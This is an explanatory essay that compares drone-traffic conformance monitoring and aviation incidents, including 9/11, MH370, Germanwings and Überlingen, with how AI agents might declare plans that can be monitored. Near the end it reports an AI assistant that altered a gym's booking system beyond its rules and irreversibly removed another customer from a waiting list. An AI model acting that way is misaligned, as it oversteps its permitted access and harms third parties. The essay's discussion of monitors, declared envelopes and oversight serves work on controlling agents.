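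Measuring conformance won't expose the problem, because an operator with oversized volumes gets an excellent score. One would also have to measure how much of each volume the drone actually used. If a drone regularly reserves 60 metres and stays within 10 metres of the centre line, its operator could give some of that space back. (The same temptation will arise when an AI agent declares its own operating envelope.)

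### Five states of a flight

F3548-21 gives each operational intent exactly one of five states at any time. The state determines which information suppliers have to exchange.

| State | Meaning | Who or what triggers it | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The plan has no forbidden conflicts and the flight has not begun | The operator's supplier, after checking the latest airspace information | Suppliers that look up or subscribe to the area |
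| Activated | The operator is using the declared airspace | The operator's staff or software, or movement of the drone | Suppliers that subscribe to the area |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its plan but may return | The supplier's software, automatically | Suppliers with flights that conflict or are close by |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to its plan | The operator's staff or software, the supplier, or a time limit | Suppliers with flights that conflict or are close by |
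| Ended | The operator has finished with the airspace | The operator's side or the supplier | Subscribers learn that the plan has gone, without details |

Suppose a gust pushes the parcel drone out of its corridor. Its supplier compares the position reports with the plan, changes the state to nonconforming and adds a volume covering where the drone is likely to be until it gets back. This volume may overlap other flights' plans, because it describes what is happening rather than what anyone has agreed to. Suppliers with flights nearby receive the update and can ask for the drone's current position. When the drone is back in its corridor, its supplier removes the extra volume and changes the state back to activated.

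A drone that stops reporting its position also becomes nonconforming after a set time, even if it is still following its plan. The rule is sensible because otherwise the easiest way to avoid an alert would be to switch off the reports. Operators who have the regulator's approval to detect deviations themselves are exempt. Someone inspecting the inside of a transmission tower, for example, may have no radio link and have to watch the drone by eye. In such cases, the other suppliers rely on what the operator tells them.

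If the drone doesn't return within the time limit, its state changes to contingent. The operator can also declare the flight contingent immediately, and should do so if it knows that a motor has failed. A contingent flight can never go back to activated and can only end. This applies even if the drone recovers after a few minutes, because by then the operators of neighbouring drones have changed their own plans and need to know that its old plan no longer holds.

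A declared fallback can greatly reduce the area the supplier has to mark. If the drone has a known emergency route or landing site, the supplier can replace the old plan with a precise set of volumes. The supplier may have to mark everywhere the drone could still reach if the operator has lost control of it. Suppose a drone has ten minutes of battery left and flies at 15 metres per second. It could reach anywhere within nine kilometres, an area of about 250 square kilometres, while an emergency route 500 metres long and 100 metres wide would cover only 0.05 square kilometres. Neighbours would therefore want an operator to settle its fallback before take-off.

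No one orders a drone out of the way. When a straying drone's new volume overlaps another flight, that flight's operator has to decide whether to replan, dodge or carry on. This saves the cost of a controller, but nobody is responsible for making sure the two operators' decisions are compatible.

### One flight or a thousand

The monitoring described so far is called *Conformance Monitoring for Situational Awareness*. It tracks one flight in real time so that others can avoid it. ASTM also defines *aggregate conformance monitoring*, which measures how well an operator has kept to its plans over many flights.

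The two can give quite different results. Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2025) note in a NASA paper, *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, that the standard's minimum conformance level is typically 95%. If an operator's drones are outside their volumes 8% of the time, that is 96 seconds of a 20-minute flight, perhaps spread over several gusts. Each time, the neighbours get a warning and the drone soon returns, so no single incident looks serious. Over 500 flights, however, it becomes obvious that the operator's volumes are too small.

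Persistent nonconformance might also mean that the operator has misjudged the drone's performance or follows poor procedures. The supplier notifies the operator, who then has to fix the cause. Fixing it matters even if nearby drones have avoided every stray one, because the overlap check assumes that drones mostly stay where their operators said they would. If they don't, drones can end up in the same airspace even when their plans don't overlap.

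ASTM therefore puts aggregate monitoring in the same role as the overlap check. Live monitoring is a separate role. A supplier may offer planning without it, but must provide the planning for any flight it monitors live.

### What went wrong in the field test

The FAA, NASA and six service suppliers tested much of this between July 2022 and April 2023, using real and simulated drones in New York, Virginia and Texas. The suppliers' displays showed operators the existing plans, and most operators found an acceptable plan on the first attempt.

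Keeping to those plans was harder. In New York, five of 105 flights left their plans unexpectedly during the final week, or about one in 21. Another 36 left their plans because the testers had arranged it. In Virginia and Texas, 34 of 255 flights left their plans unexpectedly, or about one in 7.5. The FAA attributes most of these to drones accidentally leaving their volumes, flights running past their end times and failures in the suppliers' software.

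New York's 5% is the share of flights that strayed outside their volumes, so it doesn't show that drones stayed inside them 95% of the time, as the report suggests it could. A flight that strays for ten seconds out of 20 minutes counts toward the 5%, even though it spends more than 99% of its time inside its volume. In principle, a small share of flights could also stray for a long time each.

Warnings were usually quick. F3548-21 requires a supplier to notify the others within five seconds. In New York, 95% of notifications took less than 4.5 seconds, which met the requirement, but in Virginia and Texas the figure was 7.3 seconds, which did not. The slowest notifications took 272 and 84 seconds, although the FAA thinks data collection or network problems may explain them.

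The FAA also found that several parts of the system were missing or immature:

- The suppliers had not fully implemented aggregate conformance monitoring, so the test couldn't show whether it works.
- Some suppliers' software couldn't change a plan in flight. The operator had to land the drone first.
- Suppliers drew the volumes around straying drones differently, some as circles and others as rectangles.
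- The standard gave too little guidance on what should happen when a high-priority flight conflicts with a low-priority one that has already left its plan.
- Some displays didn't make start and end times clear, and operators wanted a warning as they approached a boundary.

It was also difficult to reconstruct past flights. Several suppliers can coordinate current flights without creating a central record for investigators to check later. The FAA tested a way to request past flight data from suppliers, but 48% of the requests captured in the final test produced errors. The discovery service kept no history, so the FAA couldn't find out which suppliers had previously been active in an area and would have had to ask all of them.

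### How often can drones leave their plans?

ASTM estimates that planning reduces the probability of a mid-air collision by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The estimate depends mainly on how many drones take part and how often they deviate from their plans.

The overlap check protects a pair of drones only if both have filed plans, so its benefit depends heavily on participation. If 90% of drones take part and drones meet at random, both will have plans in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of encounters. Planning doesn't help in the other 19%, so it can reduce collisions by at most a factor of about five. A hundredfold reduction would require about 99.5% participation. The standard explicitly leaves non-participating drones to other measures, and anyone intending harm can choose not to file a plan.

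Xue and colleagues look at how often drones leave their plans, assuming that everyone takes part. Suppose one flight in x leaves its plan at some point and doesn't return, and each plan consists of n volumes of equal duration. The departure is equally likely to happen in any volume, so the chance that a flight leaves its plan in a given volume is 1/(xn). Every later volume is then invalid too, so the chance that volume i is invalid is i/(xn). This rises from 1/(xn) for the first volume to 1/x for the last, and averages about 1/(2x) when n is large.

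The paper takes 1 − 1/(2x) as the chance that all of a flight's volumes are valid. Planning protects a pair if this is true of both flights, which gives (1 − 1/(2x))². If m flights share an hour, they form m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Multiplying over all of them gives

P(planning protects the m flights) = (1 − 1/(2x))^(m(m − 1))

When planning works, the model assumes that the risk of collision is zero. When it fails, the risk is the same as it would be without any planning:

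collision risk = risk without planning × (1 − P)

If the risk without planning is 10^-4 and the target is 10^-7, planning has to remove 99.9% of the risk. With ten flights an hour and one flight in 1,000 going off plan, P is 0.9995^90, or about 0.956. The collision risk is then 4.4 × 10^-6, which is 44 times the target. To meet the target at that traffic level, only one flight in 45,000 could go off plan. With two flights an hour, one in 1,000 would meet the target.

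However, the derivation wrongly treats a flight's volumes as independent. The paper describes 1/(2x) as the chance that any volume in a flight is invalid, but a flight has an invalid volume whenever it goes off plan, which has probability 1/x. With ten volumes and x = 1,000, the paper's full formula gives a probability of about 0.55% that some volume is invalid, even though the chance that the flight goes off plan at all is only 0.1%. The figure 1/(2x) is the average chance that a given volume is invalid. That would be the right figure for the chance that a flight has already gone off plan at a random moment, but the next step of the argument requires all the volumes to be valid.

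The exponent has a similar problem. It treats pairs as independent, although each flight belongs to m − 1 of them, and so it counts the same stray drone many times. If flights go off plan independently, the chance that all m keep to their plans is (1 − 1/x)^m. Using this instead changes the limits considerably:

| Flights per hour | Pairs | Tolerable rate, from the paper's formula | Tolerable rate if all flights must keep to their plans |
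|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 45 | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 50,000 |

The paper's conclusion gives a much stricter limit for 50 flights, one in 100 million. That limit fits a risk of 10^-2 without planning, which the paper uses elsewhere for denser traffic, but not the 10^-4 used here.

Even the corrected version is pessimistic in one respect. If one drone out of ten goes off plan, the model counts planning as having failed for the whole group, although 36 of the 45 pairs don't involve that drone and are as well separated as before. The exact limits therefore deserve little trust. The more useful result is that busier airspace needs more reliable drones. Both sets of limits are also far below the rates in the field test, where one flight in 21 or one in 7.5 went off plan unexpectedly. Those trials used immature software,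 and many of the departures were probably brief or harmless, so the rates don't predict how commercial drones would perform. Still, under the corrected formula, the better of those two rates would have to fall roughly a hundredfold for planning alone to meet the target with just two flights an hour.

Whether planning alone is enough also depends on the safety target. Drones carry no passengers, so Xue and colleagues also consider injuries on the ground. They set a limit of 1.5 × 10^-5 injuries per flight hour, which would permit 766 injuries a year if 10,000 drones flew for 14 hours every day. Rural, suburban and urban areas meet this limit however often drones go off plan, because a collision there would injure less than one person on average. Over a crowd with one person per square metre, debris from the worst collision in their calculation would hit 72 people, and planning alone may no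 longer be enough. If the limit is ten injuries a year, the other areas can exceed it as well.

### Does live monitoring close the gap?

Xue and colleagues calculate when planning is insufficient, but they assume, rather than calculate, how much live monitoring would help. In their model, the supplier detects a stray drone and shares its new volumes without delay, and the operators nearby then resolve every conflict instantly and perfectly. Under these assumptions, monitoring removes all the risk, no matter how many drones go off plan.

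In practice, operators need time to receive a notification and respond to it. At 15 metres per second, a drone flies 75 metres in the five seconds the standard allows for a notification, and about 110 metres in 7.3 seconds. In the New York tests, replanning around a higher-priority flight took 74 seconds on average, long enough for a drone at that speed to travel 1.1 kilometres. The FAA warns against treating this as a typical time because of problems with the data and how the tests were run, but even a tenth of that delay would matter if two drones were approaching each other.

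There is some evidence that monitoring helps. In *Safety Assessment of Conformance Monitoring for Situational Awareness in UTM Operations*, Kuo, Xue and colleagues (2024) simulated encounters between drones that kept to their plans and drones that couldn't, at different traffic densities. They concluded that planning and live monitoring together handle such traffic more safely than planning alone. This is probably true of real traffic too, but how much safer depends on the delays, which they recommend studying next.

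The assumption that valid plans bring the risk to zero also depends on operators taking extra precautions, because volumes that contain a drone 95% of the time leave some risk that two drones will meet outside them. Xue and colleagues say their earlier work shows that an extra buffer between volumes can make this risk negligible. The buffer takes up airspace, so operators need either more accurate drones or more room to keep flights safe.

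### What the law requires

In some EU airspace, drone operators must declare their plans, but monitoring whether they keep to them may not be compulsory. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* applies in *U-space*, airspace that a member state has designated for managed drone traffic. Operators there must request authorisation from their service supplier before each flight. A recital to the regulation lists this authorisation among four mandatory services. The other three identify drones in flight, tell operators about restricted areas and inform them of other traffic.

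Conformance monitoring is an additional service. Each member state decides whether to provide it based on a risk assessment, according to Imibo's summary of the rules, *Regulation 2021/664 U-space Regulatory Framework*. A country with little drone traffic could reasonably decide it isn't worth the cost. But a U-space without it would rely on operators to notice and report their own deviations, or on the traffic information service to show others where the drones actually are.

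The United States has no general rule yet for flying drones beyond the pilot's view. Operators have needed individual waivers and exemptions, a system that AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, describes as a patchwork in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*. In August 2025 the FAA proposed replacing it with two sets of rules. Part 108 would govern the flights, and Part 146 would govern the certification of companies that supply automated data services, including traffic management.

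Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final rule, legally due by 7 December, had been under White House review since 10 July. Much of the late argument concerned aircraft outside the system of shared plans. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone, although its pilot may have no way of knowing where the drone intends to go. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January, and the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed aircraft and drones would avoid each other.

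## What happened when aircraft left their plans?

In the worst cases, people on the ground either noticed the deviation too late or noticed it and could do nothing. Monitoring can prevent harm only if the deviation is visible in the data observers have, somebody notices it in time, and somebody has the power to intervene. If several layers of protection act at once, they also have to agree. Official investigations document failures of each of these four conditions.

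### When the data disappear

On the morning of 11 September 2001, hijackers seized four American airliners. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, reconstructed what controllers saw. The hijackers switched off the transponder on three of the aircraft, and on United 175 the transponder's code changed. Radar can still pick up an aircraft whose transponder is off, but the echo doesn't show its identity or height, and controllers at the large centres usually kept such echoes off their displays.

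| Flight | First sign (Eastern time) | Controllers suspected a hijacking | Military heard of it | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 08:14, crew didn't follow an instruction to climb | 08:25 | 08:38 | 08:46 |
| United 175 | 08:47, transponder code changed | 08:53 | 09:03 | 09:03 |
| American 77 | 08:54, aircraft turned off its route | about 09:21 | 09:34, as a missing aircraft | 09:37 |
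| United 93 | 09:28, sudden descent and sounds of a struggle | 09:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

American 77 is the clearest case of controllers losing sight of an aircraft. It disappeared from the controller's display two minutes after it turned. The controller didn't know about the other hijackings and concluded that it had suffered a serious failure and crashed. Radar was still tracking it, but the software didn't display the echo for more than eight minutes. When the echo reappeared at 09:05, the aircraft was flying east towards Washington, but the controller and two managers were searching to the west and southwest, along its projected path. Nobody noticed the aircraft until 09:32, less than six minutes before it hit the Pentagon, when controllers at Dulles airport saw a fast, unidentified echo.

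United 175's transponder kept transmitting, so its deviation was visible, but nobody noticed its new transponder code for about four minutes. The controller responsible for the flight was also responsible for American 11 and was searching for it, unaware that it had just crashed. When a manager tried to report a second hijacking, the regional managers were discussing a hijacked aircraft, presumably the first one, and refused to be disturbed.

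Controllers recognised the hijacking of United 93 within about four minutes, but they didn't have the authority to act on it. At 09:36 the control centre in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters, and learned that officials much higher up had to decide. Thirteen minutes later they still hadn't decided. The military first heard of the flight four minutes after it crashed.

For three of the four flights, telling the military took longer than recognising the hijacking. Even a prompt warning might not have saved them. Two fighters took off seven minutes after the order to pursue American 11, but nobody could tell them where to fly. The procedures assumed that a hijacked crew would report the hijacking by radio or with a special transponder code, and that fighters would follow five miles behind as an escort. The procedures didn't allow for hijackers who would hide the aircraft and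 then crash it.

People on the ground could at least warn other crews, but they rarely did. A United dispatcher began sending warnings on his own initiative at 09:19. His message reached United 93 at 09:24, four minutes before the hijackers attacked, and the captain asked him to confirm it. The passengers learned of the other attacks by phone, and at 09:57 they began to storm the cockpit. The hijackers crashed the aircraft into a field about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, killing everyone on board.

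False alarms added to the confusion. Fighters took off from Virginia at 09:30 to intercept American 11, which had crashed 44 minutes earlier. The military also ordered other fighters to intercept a Delta flight that had not been hijacked.

### Lost between control centres

Northwest 188 was flying from San Diego to Minneapolis on 21 October 2009 when its crew stopped answering the radio. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the first officer acknowledged an instruction to change frequency at 18:57 Central time but probably never finished making the change. The pilots then started discussing a new system for bidding for shifts, took out their laptops and lost track of time.

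The flight crossed two blocks of airspace without calling either controller. Both controllers passed the flight on electronically, and in both blocks a new controller took over without hearing that the crew hadn't called. At 19:24 a controller noticed the silence, 27 minutes after the last call.

The aircraft stayed on its programmed route at 37,000 feet until about 20:01, when it passed the last point on the route. For an hour, a monitor that only compared the aircraft's position with its clearance would have found nothing wrong.

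Once controllers noticed the silence, they were slow to treat it as serious. Under US procedure, a flight that has been silent for five minutes may be suspicious, and controllers should handle it as a possible hijacking. The controllers on this flight instead asked the airline to message the crew, which usually worked. One supervisor saw that the electronic handover had gone through and assumed the crew were back in contact. The airline sent eight messages, which lit up a notice in the cockpit but made no sound. A manager was arranging a possible interception by fighters when the crew finally called at 20:12.

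The pilots called because a flight attendant had rung the cockpit to ask when they would land. By then they had overshot Minneapolis by more than 100 miles, according to MPR News' *NTSB seeks better communications after overflown flight* (2010). No one on the ground had noticed the silence in time, but the crew meant no harm, so they turned back and landed safely. To prevent a repeat, the NTSB recommended that controllers record their contact with pilots in a way that reaches the next controller.

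Malaysia Airlines 370 also disappeared during a handover, on 8 March 2014. The Nation's *Air traffic controllers for MH370 in KL and Saigon did not follow* reports the findings of the official investigation. At 01:19, controllers in Kuala Lumpur transferred the flight to Ho Chi Minh City, three minutes early. The crew never called the new centre. Its controllers should have told Kuala Lumpur within five minutes that they couldn't reach the flight, but they didn't do so until 01:39. An aircraft at 450 knots flies more than 110 nautical miles in those extra 15 minutes.

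MH370's transponder signal disappeared from radar about a minute after the crew's last transmission, according to The Malaysian Insight's *Air traffic control protocol lapses delayed search for MH370, says report*. The airline then mistook the flight's projected route for its live position. Controllers in Kuala Lumpur relied on incorrect information from the airline, according to AirlineRatings' *MH370 report does not rule out "unlawful interference"*. Meanwhile, military radar was tracking the aircraft back across the Malay peninsula, according to the case summary *B772 en-route suspected location southern Indian Ocean, 2014*. A projected route is based on the flight plan, so it always shows the aircraft keeping to that plan. An AI agent's own list of completed steps could mislead an overseer in the same way.

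Malay Mail (2018) reports that the controllers should also have declared a distress phase, the highest level of emergency, sooner. The flight had 239 people on board. The Malaysian ICAO Annex 13 Safety Investigation Team for MH370 wrote its *Safety Investigation Report MH370 (9M-MRO)* without the main wreckage or the flight recorders. According to Werfelman (2018), in *‘Manual Inputs’*, the team's members think the departure from the route was probably intentional but couldn't determine why it happened.

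In this case, the civil controllers relied on the transponder, so they could not see the deviation. The aircraft's silence should have alerted them, but it went unreported for too long. A faster response would have started the search earlier, though nobody knows whether it would have saved anyone.

### A descent that nobody could stop

On 24 March 2015, Germanwings 9525 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French accident investigators, the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit at 09:30:24 UTC. At 09:30:53, the co-pilot changed the altitude selected on the autopilot from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting possible. A second later, the autopilot switched to a descent.

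The aircraft was equipped to transmit its selected altitude, and every civil radar in France could receive it. In March 2015, however, French controllers' displays didn't show the selected altitude, so controllers couldn't see the earliest sign of the deviation even though it was in the data.

A controller first queried the descent at 09:33:47, almost three minutes after the change, by asking the crew what cruising level they were cleared for. The aircraft was already down to 30,000 feet. The question was sensible because the controller's record of the clearance might have been out of date. The co-pilot didn't answer. Over the next six minutes, civil controllers called ten more times on several frequencies, a military controller called three times, and the crew of another aircraft called once. The controllers declared a distress phase at 09:40, and the aircraft hit the ground in the French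 Alps at 09:41:06, killing everyone on board.

Showing the selected altitude might have given the controller almost three more minutes, but they probably wouldn't have helped. The controller could only talk to the co-pilot, who wasn't answering. The French air force ordered a fighter to take off at 09:41, and it reached the area 20 minutes later. The descent took just over ten minutes, so even if the order had gone out the moment the co-pilot changed the selected altitude, the fighter would have arrived about ten minutes too late. Its pilot also couldn't have taken over the airliner's controls.

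The captain was much closer but couldn't get through the locked cockpit door. Its designers had built it to keep attackers out. Someone outside could enter an emergency code that would open the door after 15 seconds, but anyone in the cockpit could override the code. This was a reasonable design if the danger came from the cabin. Against a danger in the cockpit, it took away the last means of intervening. (An AI agent should be easier to stop, provided that the operator can cut off its access to tools without its cooperation.)

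The selected altitude might have been more useful as a warning on the previous flight, to Barcelona that morning, when the captain also left the cockpit for a few minutes. At 07:20:50 the selected altitude dropped to 100 feet for three seconds, and from 07:22:27 it was at 100 feet for most of the next minute and three quarters. Controllers had already told the crew to descend, first to 35,000 feet and then to 21,000, so the descent itself would have looked normal.

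A controller who saw the 100-foot setting two hours before the fatal descent might have asked about it. But a pilot could easily have explained it as accidental, especially as the aircraft was following its clearance. Someone reviewing the whole sequence afterwards would have had more reason to worry than a controller who briefly saw one odd setting.

### When two layers disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, found that both had been cruising at 36,000 feet, as cleared, on crossing paths. Neither had left its plan when the conflict arose. Their clearances conflicted, so checking each aircraft against its own clearance would have shown nothing wrong.

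The controller in Zurich, who was working two stations alone while a colleague rested, noticed the danger late. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert, which the controller didn't know, and had also cut the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres. In Karlsruhe, a controller's software raised an alarm at 21:33:24 UTC, more than two minutes before the collision, which left time to intervene. Controllers there tried to phone Zurich eleven times without getting through. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules didn't allow them to intervene without first coordinating with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach.

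At 21:34:49, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their instruction. On the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended, and they collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board.

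The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed its alarm. If both crews had followed the controller, or both had followed their alarms, they would probably have avoided the collision. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing's crew had ignored their alarm and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. If both crews had obeyed their alarms and flown at the prescribed 1,500 feet per minute for 30 seconds, the aircraft would have been 1,500 feet apart.

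The rules at the time conflicted, so both crews could find support for what they did. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, said in one document that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against the alarm, and in another that they should use their best judgement. The Boeing operator's manual told crews never to do the opposite of what the alarm required. The Tupolev's manual described looking out of the window and following the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions, and the alarm as an additional aid.

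BFU recommended that crews follow the alarm whatever the controller says, unless complying would be too dangerous. ICAO now agrees, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a reference site for pilots. Putting the alarm first makes sense because the two onboard systems coordinate, so one aircraft climbs while the other descends, and they recalculate the danger every second. The Zurich controller had a worse view of the situation, and told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right when it was approaching from the left.

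The controller didn't know about the alarms either. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 23 seconds after their alarm sounded, but other transmissions partly drowned out the message. People have to agree in advance on which layer takes precedence, because in an emergency there may not be time to pass information between layers. The agent moving a customer database would need such a rule if a monitor ordered it to stop halfway through a switchover that its manager had told it to finish.

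### How often does monitoring work?

These cases show how monitoring can fail but not how often it succeeds, because investigators mostly study what went wrong. Suppose controllers correct 9,990 of 10,000 dangerous deviations and the other ten end in accidents. Investigators will write ten reports, all describing failures. They would also write ten reports of failures if there were only ten dangerous deviations and controllers corrected none of them, although the success rate would be zero instead of 99.9%.

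Measuring the success rate would require knowing how many deviations occur and how many of them controllers notice and correct, and estimating how many would have ended harmlessly anyway. If a crew realises its mistake just as the controller calls, anyone simply counting corrections will credit the controller.

Figures of this kind are hard to find. The closest in these investigations is an estimate from the Northwest case, where controllers told the NTSB that they commonly lost radio contact with airliners, sometimes several times in an eight-hour shift, and usually regained it quickly. This is weak evidence, because the controllers were estimating from memory while explaining why the silence hadn't alarmed them. Losing contact also isn't the same as leaving a clearance, and the estimate doesn't separate the cases that controllers resolved from those in which the crew noticed by themselves.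 Still, it suggests that the typical case is an innocent mistake that someone soon corrects.

Controllers can direct crews who want to cooperate. On 11 September, after the Pentagon attack, they told every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 soon did so without incident, according to the 9/11 Commission, although nobody had given such an order before.

The frequency of innocent mistakes also makes serious cases harder to recognise. A controller who loses contact with two aircraft per shift and works 200 shifts a year will see 12,000 such cases in a 30-year career, and quite possibly none of them will be a hijacking. The NTSB thought this familiarity had probably made the controllers in the Northwest case complacent. They had a rule that required them to escalate after five minutes, which should help because it doesn't depend on how worried anyone feels,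 but they didn't follow it.

There is much less evidence about deliberate deviations. Nobody on the ground prevented the crash of Germanwings 9525 or of any of the four flights on 11 September. Five flights are too few to give a success rate, and they leave out anyone who decided against deviating because they expected controllers to notice.

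## What should an AI agent declare, and how precisely?

Before it starts, an agent should precisely state its limits, its irreversible actions and its fallback, but list detailed steps only for the next stage of the work. On a two-day task, the limits can hold throughout, but a detailed list of steps will probably be wrong long before the end.

Nobody has settled what fields an AI agent's plan should have, or even whether it should be a text, a program or a set of limits. In aviation, by contrast, every airline fills in the same fields on a flight plan, and the people who read the plans know roughly what a flight from Oslo to Vienna involves.

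### Five ways to write a plan

| Form | What software can check | What the agent may still decide | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose list of steps | Very little, unless another language model interprets the text | How to carry out each step, and often what the step means | Wording so loose that it covers almost any response to a surprise |
| Ordered list of tool calls | Whether each call matches the next one on the list | Nothing | The first call that needs a retry or a different input |
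| Program | Every branch, before the program runs | Only what the program leaves open | A situation for which nobody wrote a branch |
| Graph of dependent steps | Whether the steps that must come first have finished | The order of independent steps, and how to carry out each one | A missing step, or a dependency nobody knew about |
| Operating envelope | Whether each action stays within the limits | All the steps | A surprise that makes the job impossible within the limits |

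People can easily read a plan written in prose, which matters because a person may have to approve it, but software will struggle to check the agent's actions against it. If the database agent declares that it will "check the copy", it could compare every record or glance at ten of them and still be following its plan. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) suggests a partial remedy for coding agents, which is to have the plan also name the relevant files, the conditions that must stay true, the commands that will test the result, the points to which the agent can roll back, and the risky operations. Software can then detect an edit to a file that the plan doesn't name, even if the rest of the plan is prose.

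A list of exact tool calls leaves nothing to interpretation, and software can find mistakes in it before anything runs. *No Trace, No Claim* (2026) sets out a design for database agents in which every operation has a description of its inputs, its results and the resources it uses. A plan may refer only to fields that an earlier operation produces. If the agent plans to match records by an account number that the first step doesn't return, it has to revise the plan. The paper concedes that a plan can pass this check and still answer the wrong question. Over a whole weekend, though, the bigger problem would be that the list doesn't allow for even small changes. If the 300th of 2,000 listed calls times out, retrying it is a deviation.

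A program can include the retry because it has branches. It can copy each batch, try up to three times if the copy fails, and then stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe two systems of this kind. CaMeL keeps the sequence of steps separate from the data that the steps handle, so text hidden in a customer's record can't add a step. CaMeLoT converts the agent's plan into a state machine, a map of every situation the plan can lead to, and checks it against rules about order before the agent starts. One rule might be that the agent must compare the copies before it locks the old database. Zhu and Wang found no explicit provision in either system for changing the plan once the run has begun, which is a serious gap for a job that lasts two days.

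A plan written as a graph fixes the order of two steps only when one has to wait for the other. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), the graph contains the steps, their dependencies, preconditions and expected side effects, and rules for recovering or stopping. The database agent could copy the addresses before or after the orders, as long as it finished both before comparing the copies. This is probably the best way to write the steps of a long job, because it permits harmless reordering but still lets a monitor catch a lock that comes too early.

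An envelope sets limits on money, systems and time but lists no steps. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a strict version, in which the agent attaches to each call a proof that the call keeps to the contract, instead of writing a program for the whole task. Software runs the call only if the proof holds, and it automatically ends the contract at the deadline. The agent can therefore change its whole approach after a surprise without breaking the contract. But an envelope's limits are no better than access rules at catching an early lock, so the agent should declare a graph as well.

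### A declaration for the database agent

With the switchover at four o'clock on Sunday, the agent's declaration might look like this:

| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Move all customer records to the new database, and have the website and billing software running on it by 18:00 on Sunday |
| Steps | 1. Copy the records. 2. Compare every record in the two copies. 3. At 16:00 on Sunday, lock the old database against changes. 4. Copy whatever has changed since step 1, and compare again. 5. Switch the website and billing to the new database, which stays locked. 6. Open the new database to changes. |
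| Systems touched | Old customer database: read and lock. New customer database: read and write. Website and billing: only the setting that selects the database |
| Data leaving the company | None. Progress messages contain counts, never records |
| Spending limit | $2,000 on computing, with an expected cost of $900 |
| Irreversible actions | Step 6 only. The agent deletes nothing from the old database |
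| Checkpoints | The database manager approves step 3 after seeing the comparison, and step 6 after trying out the website and billing. If nobody approves step 6 by 17:30, the agent follows its fallback |
| Declared fallback | Before step 6: return the website and billing to the old database, unlock it, stop and call the manager. After step 6: leave the new database in service, change nothing more and call the manager |

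Writing all this down can expose faults in the plan itself. An envelope that named only the two databases would make the switchover a deviation, because the agent also has to change a setting in both the website and the billing software. The fallback "leave the old system in service and stop" is safe only until step 6. After that, customers will have changed their details in the new database, and going back would lose those changes. The new database therefore stays locked until the manager has tried out both services, so that the agent can still go back if something is wrong.

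An agent should declare irreversible actions separately, because it may take one that nobody thought to forbid. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that when a user asked an AI assistant to book classes at an Australian gym, the assistant altered the booking system to reserve them further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. If the assistant had declared that it would take no irreversible actions, the removal would have counted as a deviation. To prevent it, the monitor would still have had to recognise the removal as irreversible and block it beforehand.

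A vague version of the database declaration might read:

> Migrate the customer data to the new system over the weekend and test it thoroughly. Use company systems as needed, keep costs reasonable and take care with sensitive data. Contact the team if serious problems arise.

An agent that followed the detailed declaration would also satisfy this one, but so would an agent that locked the old database at seven on Friday evening, which counts as the weekend, or opened the payroll database, which is a company system. It could spend $15,000 if it considered that reasonable. It could send the records to an outside testing service over an encrypted connection and count that as taking care, or delete the old database afterwards, since many people would consider that part of a migration. The only safeguard is that the agent must contact the team about serious problems, and the agent decides which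 problems are serious.

A simple test for each line of a declared plan is to ask which entry in the action record would violate it. "Keep costs reasonable" fails this test because no bill clearly violates it, whereas a bill for $2,001 would violate a limit of $2,000.

An agent should be exact about anything that would do serious harm if it went wrong or would be hard to undo, and about anything other people rely on, such as the time of the lock. It can leave out the size of a batch, which harms nobody. If it declared that it would copy 5,000 records every 40 seconds, a slow network on Friday night would set off alerts until morning, and the manager would learn to ignore them.

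An agent's operator is tempted to declare generous limits, just as a drone's operator is tempted to declare an oversized flight volume. If the plan lists the expected cost next to the spending limit, the manager can see when the limit is too generous. A limit of $2,000 for a $900 job leaves some room for unexpected costs, but a limit of $20,000 would need an explanation.

### Declaring one stage at a time

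On Friday evening, neither the agent nor the manager knows everything in the old database. Suppose the agent discovers overnight that 2% of the addresses don't fit the new system's format. Somebody then has to decide whether to shorten them, split them or leave them for staff to correct. The plan couldn't have included that step because nobody knew that some addresses wouldn't fit.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes the same difficulty with agents that make business decisions. A draft contract defines what the agent should do, but it doesn't show that the company's data can support that task. Checking the data may reveal missing fields, outdated copies or sources that contradict each other. The findings then go to the contract's owner, who can narrow the task, choose a different source or add cases in which the agent must abstain. Only the owner can change the contract, although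 the agent can report problems.

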